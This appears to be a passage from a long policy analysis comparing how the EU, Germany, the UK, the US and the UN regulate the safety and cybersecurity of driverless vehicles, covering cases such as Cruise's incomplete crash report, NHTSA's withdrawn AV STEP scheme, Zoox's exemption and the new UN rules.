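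In 2022 the manufacturer had to make sure that its suppliers managed safety properly. Since March 2026 this duty has also covered any other organisation involved in putting the system into use, which would include a taxi operator. This change is less conspicuous but may matter more for safety. Regulation No. 155 has no equivalent duty for cybersecurity, a gap the UK wants to close.

### Germany: a permit, an area and a supervisor

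Germany's law on autonomous driving took effect in July 2021, a year before the Commission adopted its regulation, and a detailed ordinance followed in 2022. A driverless minibus needs an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, a state authority's approval for the area in which it will run, and ordinary vehicle registration. The federal authority can judge whether the minibus handles right turns in general, and the state authority can examine the junctions on its route. The EU regulation leaves traffic and local operation to the member states, so a minibus with EU approval still needs an approved operating area.

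The law also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the driving function from outside the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the minibus all the time. If the minibus can only pass a double-parked lorry by crossing a solid line, it stops and sends the supervisor a suggested route with the data needed to judge it. NHTSA described the same dilemma in 2016 and asked companies to settle it openly, while German law has a person decide each time.

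The minibus must check any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies, and stop safely instead if the manoeuvre would endanger somebody. This protects people from a tired supervisor's mistakes and from an intruder impersonating the supervisor, provided that the intruder has not gained access to the software that does the checking.

The manufacturer must provide separate proofs of functional safety and IT security. For IT security, it must carry out a risk assessment and show that the vehicle's electronics and any connected electronics are secure against attack throughout development and operation. It must also show that the radio link is secure. If the link breaks or somebody gains unauthorised access to it, the Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle to put itself into a minimal risk condition.

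This rule connects safety and cybersecurity more directly than any other in the three regimes. It decides for the engineers whether the vehicle should stop or drive on, but it also lets anyone with a jammer stop every minibus within range. A minibus that follows the rule can also create another hazard, for example by stopping across a tram line.

If the manufacturer discovers tampering, it must inform the German federal and state authorities immediately. This rule is much better than the EU's annual reporting requirement for attacks that hurt nobody, because other operators may be using the same software.

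The law does not set an acceptable death rate. The vehicle must obey traffic law and have a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not choose between them based on personal characteristics such as age. The Commission adopted a similar rule in 2022, but by then the U.S. Department of Transportation had dropped the question of how vehicles should make such choices from its guidance.

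### The UK's careful and competent driver

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely" and "legally". It drives safely if it reaches "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. These definitions are almost circular, so the Act also requires a Statement of Safety Principles to explain what counts as acceptable. According to the *Explanatory Notes* (2024), the aim is for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

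The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement takes effect, and the UK Parliament reserved the final decision for a vote in both Houses. The UK government published a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June 2026 and accepted comments until 9 September. The draft contains ten principles, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards proactively, driving predictably and interacting safely with emergency services.

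Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard for a machine that never gets tired. The government replied that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It also argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that requiring one would delay vehicles that could save lives.

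The part about measurement is less convincing, because the government has not defined "careful and competent" in a measurable way either. People in its research workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The draft turns it into behaviours, and officials are adapting the framework that examiners use to assess human drivers. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, is considering a more concrete standard based on drivers good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which would give assessors a real group of people to compare the car with.

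Behaviour is still a sensible basis for a decision before deployment, because an examiner can see whether a taxi leaves enough room for a cyclist but has no crash record to consult. However, software can fail in ways that a driving test won't reveal. A learner who passes the test at one junction can probably handle the next, but a driverless taxi may handle a thousand junctions and then misread one because of an unusual shadow. The examiner's framework therefore also needs the wider evidence from simulation and audits.

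Respondents also suggested a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government rejected this because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, which the 30-million-hour calculation supports. The government cites larger-scale evidence from the United States, where Waymo's research found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. At an average of 20 mph, that is about 2.8 million hours, which is enough to draw some conclusions about injuries but less than a tenth of what the EU's figure for deaths would require.

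The government cautions that Waymo's results may not apply to other companies or to Britain. Its tenth principle would require comparisons with human drivers to use similar places and sober, attentive British drivers, so a company could not rely on outperforming the average driver in Phoenix.

The ten principles do not include cybersecurity. The government considered a principle on cyber resilience but decided that it belonged elsewhere in the framework. The UK government (2025) described type approval, where UN Regulation No. 155 applies, as the stage that checks whether a vehicle is technically safe. Authorisation then deals with whether the vehicle can drive itself. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the government's December 2025 call for evidence, covers cybersecurity separately from authorisation, in a section of about two pages in the chapter on vehicles already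 on the road.

British industry mostly wants Britain to have the same rules as other countries. techUK, the technology industry's association, asked the government in its *Call for Evidence* (2026) to write the new UN rules for driverless vehicles into British law. The government also favours alignment with international rules, which is one of its reasons for not setting a higher standard.

### Who sees both files

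The three regimes have different benchmarks, and they differ at least as much in how the evidence reaches the people who judge it.

| | EU | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmark | No more risk than a comparable vehicle with a driver, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario | Obeys traffic law, avoids and reduces harm | Equivalent to careful and competent human drivers (draft) |
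| Who assesses the driving | A national approval authority, often through a technical service | Federal Motor Transport Authority, with a state authority for the area | An approval authority, then the Secretary of State |
| Who assesses cybersecurity | An approval authority under No. 155, possibly a different one | Federal Motor Transport Authority | An approval authority under No. 155 |
| Does one assessor see both? | Not necessarily | Yes, one agency receives both proofs | Possibly at type approval, but the authorisation principles leave cybersecurity out |

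Suppose a driverless taxi stops abruptly in its lane whenever its software suspects a cyberattack. In Germany, the same agency holds the description of this response and the analysis of dangerous stops, so its officials can compare the two, though they may fail to do so if they work in different departments. Under the EU regulation, the assessor may see only a certificate number from another country's authority and would have to request the supporting documents.

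In the UK, the result depends on the details the government adds to the framework. An official who applies the fifth principle, predictable behaviour, ought to object to the sudden stop. But the taxi stops this way only when it detects an attack, so the official will never see it in a driving assessment. The government could address this gap without adding an eleventh principle by requiring every applicant for authorisation to list the security measures that change how the vehicle moves.

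### Approvals and the argument about secrecy

In November 2022 Bosch and Mercedes-Benz announced that Germany's federal authority had approved their driverless parking system for a garage at Stuttgart airport, where the cars moved slowly inside one building. By September 2026 Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) reported "a wave of approvals across the EU", from Tesla's FSD to driverless lorries between Lidl's warehouses. Only the lorries are driverless, because Tesla's system still needs a driver to supervise it. Its approval therefore does not show whether a manufacturer can meet the EU rules for vehicles without a driver.

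Companies testing in several countries have had to follow each country's law separately. In June 2026, France, Germany, Italy and 14 other countries signed a declaration on coordinating tests across borders, Euronews' *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026) reported. The declaration is a political promise and doesn't change any approval requirement, but testing a taxi on both Spanish roundabouts and German streets with tram lines should produce better evidence than testing it in one country.

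The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objects to how the EU makes such decisions. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned that an "unelected committee meeting behind closed doors" could allow hands-off driving in cities based on a single national approval. The complaint was about driver assistance, but it also applies to driverless vehicles, because the Commission consulted a committee of national representatives on both of its regulations for them.

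The representatives answer to elected governments, and anyone can read the finished regulations. That is a fair defence of the rules, but it does not help a cyclist who wants to know how a particular minibus performed at right turns. The authority already has to attach a summary of its assessment, including the scenarios it tested, to each approval certificate. Publishing that summary without the trade secrets would take little effort and would give the public more information than most American self-assessments do.

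## 2023 to 2026: US exemptions, a national strategy and planned performance standards

A European authority can inspect the hazard analysis of a driverless minibus before the vehicle carries passengers, whereas NHTSA usually has to wait until a driverless taxi is in service. Much of what NHTSA then learns comes from the taxi's operator. In October 2023, one operator left the worst part of a crash out of a federally required report.

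### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

The taxi was manoeuvring to reach a minimal risk condition. According to engineers whom Cruise hired afterwards, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to leave the lane. The U.S. Department of Transportation's 2017 guidance also described a stop outside an active lane as preferable. Leaving the lane is appropriate for a car with a flat tyre, but this car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software.

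More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day, according to a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In the briefings, staff left officials to notice the dragging for themselves in a video of the crash, but a poor internet connection kept interrupting the video. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its written reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, the binding order on crash reporting. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

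Because the reports were compulsory, the authorities could punish Cruise. It paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024. Two months later it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service that December.

The penalties came about a year after the crash, and they depended on officials learning what the video showed. A Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment offers much weaker protection against omissions, since NHTSA does not check whether it is complete. There is little reason to trust a company's voluntary assessment if the company would omit the dragging of a pedestrian from a report required by law.

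### An outside examiner

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary scheme, AV STEP, in which outsiders would check companies' claims. A company that joined would have given NHTSA evidence of how it designs and runs its vehicles, accepted conditions on their use, and reported both regularly and after certain events. NHTSA planned to publish much of this material.

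The scheme had two levels. Step 1 was for prototype vehicles, like Uber's car in Tempe, that rely on trained staff to watch them constantly and take over when necessary. Step 2 was for vehicles without such staff, like Cruise's taxi. NHTSA wanted a more rigorous assessment at Step 2 because a company could no longer argue, as it could at Step 1, that a person would make up for a weakness in the software.

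An independent assessor would have examined the company's use of industry standards, its safety case, and a few other matters such as staff training. NHTSA would have let the assessor decide which standards were relevant, because it thought the standards were still developing and some conflicted. The assessor would then have stated whether the vehicle conformed to each one fully, partly or not at all, and considered the company's reasons for any departure.

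NHTSA did not prescribe a format for the safety case either, but it listed nine aspects that every assessor had to analyse.

| Aspect of the safety case | What the assessor would ask about a driverless taxi |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Has the company found the hazards and faults that matter? |
| Risk management | Does it have a suitable remedy for each? |
| System evolution | How does it keep the taxi safe as the software changes? |
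| Safety performance indicators | Which figures does it watch, and at what value does it act? |
| Traffic law | How does it find the local rules and check that the taxi obeys them? |
| Fallback and assistance | Can staff in the car or at a remote centre really help when needed? |
| Human factors | How might staff, passengers or other road users behave around the taxi? |
| Crash avoidance | Has it considered the full range of imminent crashes, including in the dark and in bad weather? |
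| Tool qualification | Do its simulators represent reality accurately? |

The assessor would also have reviewed the safety management system. NHTSA wanted to know whether managers discourage staff from raising concerns, how long people work at a stretch, and how the company decides to pause its service after an incident. These questions would have been relevant to Uber before the Tempe crash and to Cruise, where people knew about the dragging but the report omitted it.

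The company would have chosen and paid the assessor, who might hope for more work from it. NHTSA tried to limit this conflict of interest by ruling out fees that depended on the result and assessors with a financial interest in it. The assessor would have had to list any restrictions on access to documents or data. A company could still have looked for a lenient assessor, but it would have had to tell NHTSA about any other assessments it had started, including ones it stopped early.

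NHTSA wrote that existing tests cannot conclusively determine the safety of an ADS, and that acceptance would mainly reflect a company's sound engineering processes and adequate resources. A European authority learns roughly the same from its audit, before it tests the vehicle.

### A security plan for the data

In its AV STEP proposal, NHTSA acknowledged that the sensors, computers and communications of automated vehicles introduce cyber risks, but it did not propose that participants meet any particular cybersecurity standard. It asked the public how companies should show that they had taken proper precautions. The only firm cybersecurity requirement was a data governance plan explaining who may see the data relevant to the programme, how the company protects the data from corruption, and how it would detect and respond to an incident.

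This plan would have helped protect crash records from tampering. It would have done less to stop a forged braking command, because a company can secure its records and still leave the path from the communication unit to the brakes open. None of the nine aspects of the safety case mentions attacks. An assessor could have counted them among the "operational hazards" or chosen ISO/SAE 21434 as a relevant standard, but a less thorough assessor could have done neither. NHTSA also noted that the assessor's check on data recording would not necessarily have to cover the data governance plan. The assessor might therefore have examined how the taxi drives without anyone outside the company and NHTSA examining its security.

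### Why NHTSA withdrew the proposal

NHTSA withdrew the AV STEP proposal in June 2026, before it took effect. The agency had wanted to oversee a substantial share of automated driving through the programme but concluded that few companies would join, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), the carmakers' association, had warned in its comments that for most companies the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits. It preferred an objective standard that companies could certify themselves against. The ACES Mobility Coalition saw no "meaningful regulatory or safety benefits" in the scheme. Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessor and how much oversight to leave to the states.

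The National Safety Council drew the opposite conclusion from the same weakness, low participation, and asked NHTSA to make the programme compulsory. This is the better answer. If companies stay out because an examination is a burden, those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stay out, and a voluntary scheme will mostly examine the companies that need it least. But a compulsory programme would have required NHTSA to specify exactly what an assessor must find, and the agency thought the data and methods for minimum performance standards did not yet exist.

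According to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), another reason NHTSA gave was that its newer measures, especially the 2025 framework and a wider programme of exemptions, served its aims better.

### The framework of April 2025

The Department of Transportation announced the framework on 24 April 2025. Its three principles are to prioritise the safety of vehicles already on the road, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers, and enable commercial deployment. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes what followed.

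Many of the barriers come from standards that assume a car has a driver. The brake standard, for instance, requires a foot pedal, which nobody would use in a car without a driver's seat. In 2026 NHTSA proposed changes to the standards on brakes, gear displays, windscreen wipers and other equipment. These changes would let companies use the ordinary certification process for cars without manual controls.

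The proposed brake rule would still require every car to stop within the same distance. According to Crowell & Moring, NHTSA would measure that distance for a car without a brake pedal from the moment the ADS sends its braking command. This is a fair test of the brakes, but it doesn't test whether the ADS brakes when it should, so Uber's car in Tempe could have passed it.

Another part of the proposal helps with security, whether or not NHTSA intended it. It requires on-board systems to control the brakes, so a car that could brake only on outside commands would not comply. Jamming the radio link therefore could not prevent a compliant car from stopping, but the requirement does not address forged commands.

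The framework also kept compulsory crash reports, in a shorter form. From June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. This work is useful and counters the criticism that the framework is pure deregulation, but it begins only after a vehicle has crashed.

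### Zoox and the steering wheel

Until the new standards are ready, a company that wants to build a car without pedals needs one of two kinds of federal exemption. A special exemption covers purposes such as research and demonstrations. NHTSA limited these to imported vehicles until 2025, when it extended them to American-built ones. A general exemption allows commercial use. To grant one, NHTSA must invite public comment and find that the exemption is in the public interest and meets one of four statutory tests, for example that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard.

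Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. It received a special exemption in August 2025 and, on 30 July 2026, the first general exemption for the commercial use of such a robotaxi. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 a year for two years, while the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* gives the number as 2,500 vehicles for two years. The law limits such exemptions to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, which supports Fischer's reading.

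NHTSA has changed how it supervises vehicles under a general exemption. In the past it attached one fixed set of conditions to the exemption, or none. Under the new approach, the exemption permanently requires the company to follow an operational authorisation, a separate document that NHTSA can change. The first authorisation matches what the software can do now. If the company wants to drive in more places or at higher speeds, it requests a new one, and NHTSA can change the terms if a safety problem appears.

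This gives NHTSA something like the German system of permits and approved areas. It also suits software better than a fixed condition does, because an update may change the behaviour of a taxi that was safe at 40 km/h in one district. NHTSA could also use the authorisations to collect better evidence. If Zoox added 2,500 taxis at the start of each year and each ran for ten hours a day, they would complete about 27 million hours in two years. That is close to the 30 million hours without a death that would show the taxis meet the EU's indicative threshold. NHTSA would only have to make Zoox report hours and miles along with its crashes.

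However, NHTSA has this power over Zoox because the company's car lacks manual controls. A taxi with a steering wheel and pedals can meet every federal standard, in which case its maker needs no exemption or authorisation, even if the car uses the same software on the same streets. Cruise's taxi in San Francisco, for example, had a steering wheel. As NHTSA rewrites the standards to fit cars without manual controls, fewer companies will need exemptions, and the agency will gradually lose its best tool for setting conditions in advance, which the planned performance standards would have to replace.

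NHTSA has published interim guidance on what to include in an application for a general exemption. It is not the long-awaited successor to the 2017 guidance, and the notice introducing it does not mention cybersecurity.

### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, three weeks before the Zoox decision, NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency services. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

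According to Fischer, NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", a SOTIF term, rather than a rare edge case. By using the term, NHTSA made clear that it regards a taxi driving past a row of flares as a safety problem even if no part of the taxi is broken.

In the letter, NHTSA asked developers to bring solutions to meetings by the end of the month and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that failed to act. The letter was not a rule, and it set no standard and named no company. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* describes it as urging developers to find fixes. A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was working on new requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

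NACTO, an association of city transport officials, told NHTSA in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) that emergency crews have been unable to move driverless vehicles quickly out of the way. It asked for better guidance on this and clear expectations for remote assistance. NACTO does not oppose the vehicles and thinks they could help blind people, for example, but it warns that introducing them haphazardly would make streets less safe and more congested.

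A quick way for firefighters to move a stopped taxi could also help a thief. If every fire engine carries a code that releases the vehicle, somebody will eventually copy it. Companies would have to decide how firefighters prove who they are, and whether a crew can still move the taxi if that proof fails during a fire. The British Standards Institution's locked door poses the same problem.

### The strategy of September 2026

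The U.S. Department of Transportation published *America Leads* (2026), its national strategy for automated vehicles for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, on 3 September. Fischer (2026) writes in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy replaces the department's series of policy statements going back to 2016 and creates no binding obligations.

The department's strategy aims to prioritise safety, provide regulatory certainty, promote American innovation, and make it easier for automated vehicles to cross state lines. The safety goal includes "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

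The department expects automated vehicles to drive safely on existing infrastructure and does not ask road owners to invest in connected equipment for them, which is almost the opposite of the European research council ERTRAC's view. This saves cities money and means that automated taxis don't depend on cameras operated by others. But the department also plans to share real-time data about closures along interstate highways and to make traffic rules machine-readable. A falsified closure or speed limit could mislead every vehicle that relies on it, so someone will have to secure these data even if no vehicle strictly needs them.

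The department also wants other countries to recognise American self-certification, which would make exporting easier. European authorities have little apparent reason to accept a manufacturer's certificate for driving software when the United States has no standard for what the software must do.

Trade press reactions were mixed. *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built*, on the website TheTrucker.com, criticised the department's announcement for setting goals without a path to them. That was a fair description of the announcement, though Fischer lists many rules and exemptions already under way. The site's coverage was more positive by late October, when Garner-Bunch (2026), in *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*, described a clearer path from limited to broader deployment. Lockridge (2026) thought the strategy could help remove obstacles for automated lorries that cross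 state lines.

### The missing successor to the 2017 guidance

The day after the strategy appeared, Fischer wrote that NHTSA was still preparing a successor to *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. The new document will again be voluntary, and Fischer expects it to cover remote operation, wireless software updates, emergency services and safety management systems.

These additions are sensible. The 2017 guidance was little help with a remote assistant in another state or a car whose software changes every few weeks, and a section on safety management would address federal investigators' criticism after the Tempe crash. Cybersecurity, the seventh of the 12 elements in 2017, is not on Fischer's list. It may remain a separate element, since the list includes only expected topics, or NHTSA may cover it in the parts on updates and remote operation.

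The advantage of folding cybersecurity into the other elements is that an engineer writing about remote operation would have to consider a failed connection and a hijacked one together, which the 2017 guidance never required. But attacks through other routes, such as a garage's diagnostic tool or tape on a road sign, would then have no obvious place. A separate cybersecurity element, with a cross-reference in each of the others, would cover both remote connections and these other routes, and would take NHTSA about a page.

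There are some signs that cybersecurity has become a lower priority for NHTSA. In a January 2025 report to Congress, the agency mentioned its research on vehicle cybersecurity and its cooperation with other agencies. The second report after that, NHTSA (2026), has headings for functional safety, crashworthiness and human factors but does not mention cybersecurity. A workshop on automated driving in November 2025 had nine topics, which included safety cases but not cybersecurity. This doesn't prove that NHTSA has stopped the research, as the later report covers only six months.

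### Standards for competent driving

NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving, which it expects to turn into one or more binding federal safety standards. A company would have to certify that its software met them, as it already does for brakes and seat belts. The certification label on a driverless taxi would then, for the first time, cover how the vehicle drives.

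The agency plans to issue an advance notice, the same preliminary step it took in 2020, with a target date of October 2026. It wants to identify and test "behavioral competencies", things the vehicle must be able to do, such as, perhaps, stopping for a firefighter's hand signal. According to Sidley, it will also look for metrics that predict and track safety for each competency.

The idea resembles the 28 driving skills in NHTSA's 2016 policy, which the department dropped a year later. A test objective enough for the law may still be one that a manufacturer can program its car to pass. As a partial answer, NHTSA is studying augmented reality, in which a real car on a test track reacts to virtual objects. Engineers could present the same car with hundreds of virtual pedestrians at different distances and speeds without endangering anybody. A standard could set the ranges and let the tester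 choose the exact values, as the EU does, provided the courts regard that as objective.

To set a pass mark, NHTSA needs data on how well automated vehicles perform now. In July 2026 it began a three-year, $5 million project with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of SAE International. The consortium, ASCEND, is to supply performance data for the national standard. In March the department awarded five times as much, $25 million, for research on automated vehicles in rural areas. If the standard has to wait for the project's results, it is unlikely to be ready before 2029, when the companies may be running many times more taxis than they are now.

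Developers have reason to like the plan, since they asked for an objective standard and would prefer one national test to many state ones. The administration classifies the project as deregulation for the same reason. Inside Global Tech (2026) reports that agencies across the department are removing rules under a presidential order on deregulation, and NHTSA counts even its first standard for driving software as part of that effort.

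None of these measures will reveal much about how well an automated taxi withstands attacks, because a competence test shows how it drives when nobody is interfering with it. Audits like those under UN Regulation No. 155 could fill this gap, but requiring them in the United States would probably take an Act of Congress or a broad reading of NHTSA's powers.

### Security by country of origin

The strictest US rule on car cybersecurity comes from the Commerce Department rather than the Department of Transportation. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, which covers connected vehicles, in January 2025, and it took effect that March. The rule bars certain hardware and software with a sufficient link to China or Russia from passenger vehicles sold in the United States.

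| What the rule bars | From |
|---|---|
| Software for automated driving or for the car's outside connections | Model year 2027 |
| Connected cars from manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control, even if they build them in the United States | Model year 2027 |
| Hardware for the car's outside connections, such as a cellular modem | Model year 2030 |

Manufacturers and importers have to file declarations of conformity with the bureau and keep records to support them. The rule is binding and carries penalties for false declarations, which makes it stronger than anything NHTSA has issued on cybersecurity. However, it covers only who made the software and who controls that company, not whether the software has security flaws. A rule like this would not have kept the Jeep off the road, because the flaws in its radio had nothing to do with China or Russia.

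There is still a good argument for it. Threat analysts ordinarily assume that a supplier is careless at worst. But a supplier controlled by a hostile government could deliver clean software, pass every test, and send a harmful update years later with a valid digital signature. Penetration tests and audits offer little protection against this, because there is nothing harmful to find when they are carried out. Excluding the supplier is a reasonable remedy if the danger lies in who can send the update.

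The hardware ban covers communication equipment but not lidar or cameras, although a sensor that misreports an obstacle could also cause a crash. Companies may also keep using Chinese or Russian software that existed before 17 March 2026, as long as no company with Chinese or Russian links maintains it after that date. Other developers then have to find and fix vulnerabilities in code they did not write, which could make cars easier to attack in the short term.

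NHTSA's leadership has adopted some of the same language. Zoldi's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* reports that the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, has presented automated vehicles as a matter of economic strength and technological leadership as well as safety. But Commerce receives declarations about suppliers, while NHTSA receives crash reports. Neither routinely receives the threat analysis that would show how a malicious software update could affect a vehicle's brakes.

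### What Congress might require

On 22 July 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for higher limits on exemptions, standards written for driverless vehicles, mandatory safety management systems, and a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. Mandatory safety management systems would bring the United States closer to the European rules than anything in the department's strategy. The strategy does not change the division of powers between Washington and the states, so the states will keep their current powers unless Congress agrees to the pilot programme.

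California used its own permit powers to take Cruise's taxis off the road within weeks, while NHTSA's penalty against the company took almost a year. If companies could avoid such state powers by joining a voluntary federal programme, that programme would need a way to act at least as quickly as California did.

Several bills were before Congress in 2026:

- The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), a draft by Representative Bob Latta dated January, would change NHTSA's authority over vehicles with an ADS and provide "safety measures" for them. It is the most natural home for a compulsory safety case.
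- The BUILD America 250 Act would renew federal funding for roads and transit. It includes what its supporters call the first national framework for automated commercial vehicles, and a House committee had advanced it by the end of July.
- The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, by Representative Kevin Mullin, would turn NHTSA's letter on emergency scenes into law.

Mullin's bill sets the most precise requirements. Companies would have to give emergency services a guide to each vehicle, run a hotline that answers within 30 seconds, and keep their vehicles out of an area for up to 72 hours, starting within two minutes of an official notice. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum standards for how the vehicles support emergency crews. San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief back the bill.

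The official notice would be very useful at a fire, but it would also attract attackers. Anyone who could forge one could clear a district of driverless taxis, or perhaps trap them at its edge. Two minutes is too short to check by telephone, so the companies' computers would have to verify the sender automatically. The rescue guides pose a milder version of the problem. The bill would make them publicly searchable, so the instructions firefighters need for disabling a vehicle would also be available to people who want to stop one for other reasons.

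An earlier SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed in September 2017, would have required safety assessments and barred manufacturers from selling automated vehicles without a written cybersecurity plan for detecting and responding to attacks and vulnerabilities. The Senate never passed the bill. In the same month as the House vote, the Department of Transportation published guidance that made both the assessments and the plans voluntary.

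## 2024 to 2026: the UN rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum in Geneva adopted two sets of rules that require developers to have a safety management system and to make a safety case for every automated driving system. The United States helped write the rules and supported them, but it will probably not turn the text into American law. Congress has yet to decide whether American developers must have a safety management system.

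A single expert group drafted both sets from 2024, building on several years of work. It chose to rely mainly on the manufacturer's own safety argument, along with outside checks and on-road monitoring, and less on strict tests with pass marks. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group, explained this to the forum in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

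### One text, two legal effects

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to the 1998 Agreement, and draft UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement. Many of their requirements differ only in paragraph number. The main difference is who judges the evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that, shortly before the vote, the drafters replaced "approval authority" with "assessment" in one paragraph of the global regulation. They probably did so because countries with self-certification have no approval authority.

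| | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| Status in early December 2026 | Established, but binds no manufacturer until a country adopts it | Draft, open to objections until the end of January 2027 |
| Who judges the evidence | Whoever national law appoints | An approval authority, often with a technical service |
| Effect in other countries | None | Countries applying the regulation must accept each other's approvals |

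Each member of the 1998 Agreement now has to decide whether to adopt the global regulation. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that finds it cannot adopt the regulation should tell the forum why in writing.

No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 Agreement that they had six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. Until then, a manufacturer that wants approval for a driverless taxi has to use EU or national rules. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month, but the six-month objection period makes that impossible for No. 185.

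The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations, so that they still make sense for a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals.

### What the vehicle must do

Both sets of rules require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver". British law uses the phrase "careful and competent". Neither the UN drafters nor the British government set a numerical threshold for these terms.

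The requirements cover three kinds of situation. In nominal situations, everything works and traffic is ordinary, so the taxi must follow traffic rules, react properly to emergency vehicles and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. In critical situations, a collision threatens, and the taxi must avoid it or at least make it less severe. In failure situations, part of the system or the vehicle has stopped working, and the taxi must either cope with the loss or stop.

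Sidley quotes a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) considers this unachievable because sensors can be obscured, other people behave unpredictably and cars need time to stop. The objection is only partly right. If another driver runs a red light and hits a driverless taxi, the taxi has not caused the collision. But if the taxi hits a child because dirt covered its camera, it probably has, and the rule contains no exception for obscured sensors.

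Under a practical interpretation SAE International proposed for the approval stage, the manufacturer would analyse the root cause of any collision during its road tests or the assessor's tests (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If the automated driving system had contributed, the manufacturer would show before approval how it had dealt with the cause.

After a collision, the vehicle must remain stationary unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs otherwise. Cruise's taxi in San Francisco would have broken this rule when it moved off with a woman underneath. The Alliance correctly points out that an officer may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States, but a blocked lane seems preferable to the risk of dragging someone.

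A vehicle that cannot continue must fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's name for a minimal risk condition. The new name is more accurate because a taxi that stops in a motorway lane has reduced the risk but not minimised it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International noted in April that the regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop and does not require a report just because a vehicle stopped in one. A taxi that stops across tram tracks may therefore count as having reached the required condition.

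A system that relies on a person to take over has to check that the person is ready before handing back control, partly by where they are looking. The draft guidance divides the relevant area into zones such as the windscreen, mirrors and instrument display, and accepts that a look at one zone may sometimes be enough. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a stricter rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The person would have to be able to reach the controls and to have responded properly to the handover, and the system could require glances at several areas. The Tempe crash supports their case, because Uber's operator glanced up at the windscreen about a second before the impact and was still not ready to drive.

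### What the manufacturer must show

The manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers the vehicle from development to the end of its use, with regular internal and external audits. The European Commission has proposed adding a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and dividing responsibilities more clearly between manufacturers and operators. The clearer division would matter for a taxi whose manufacturer designs the remote assistance while another company employs the assistants.

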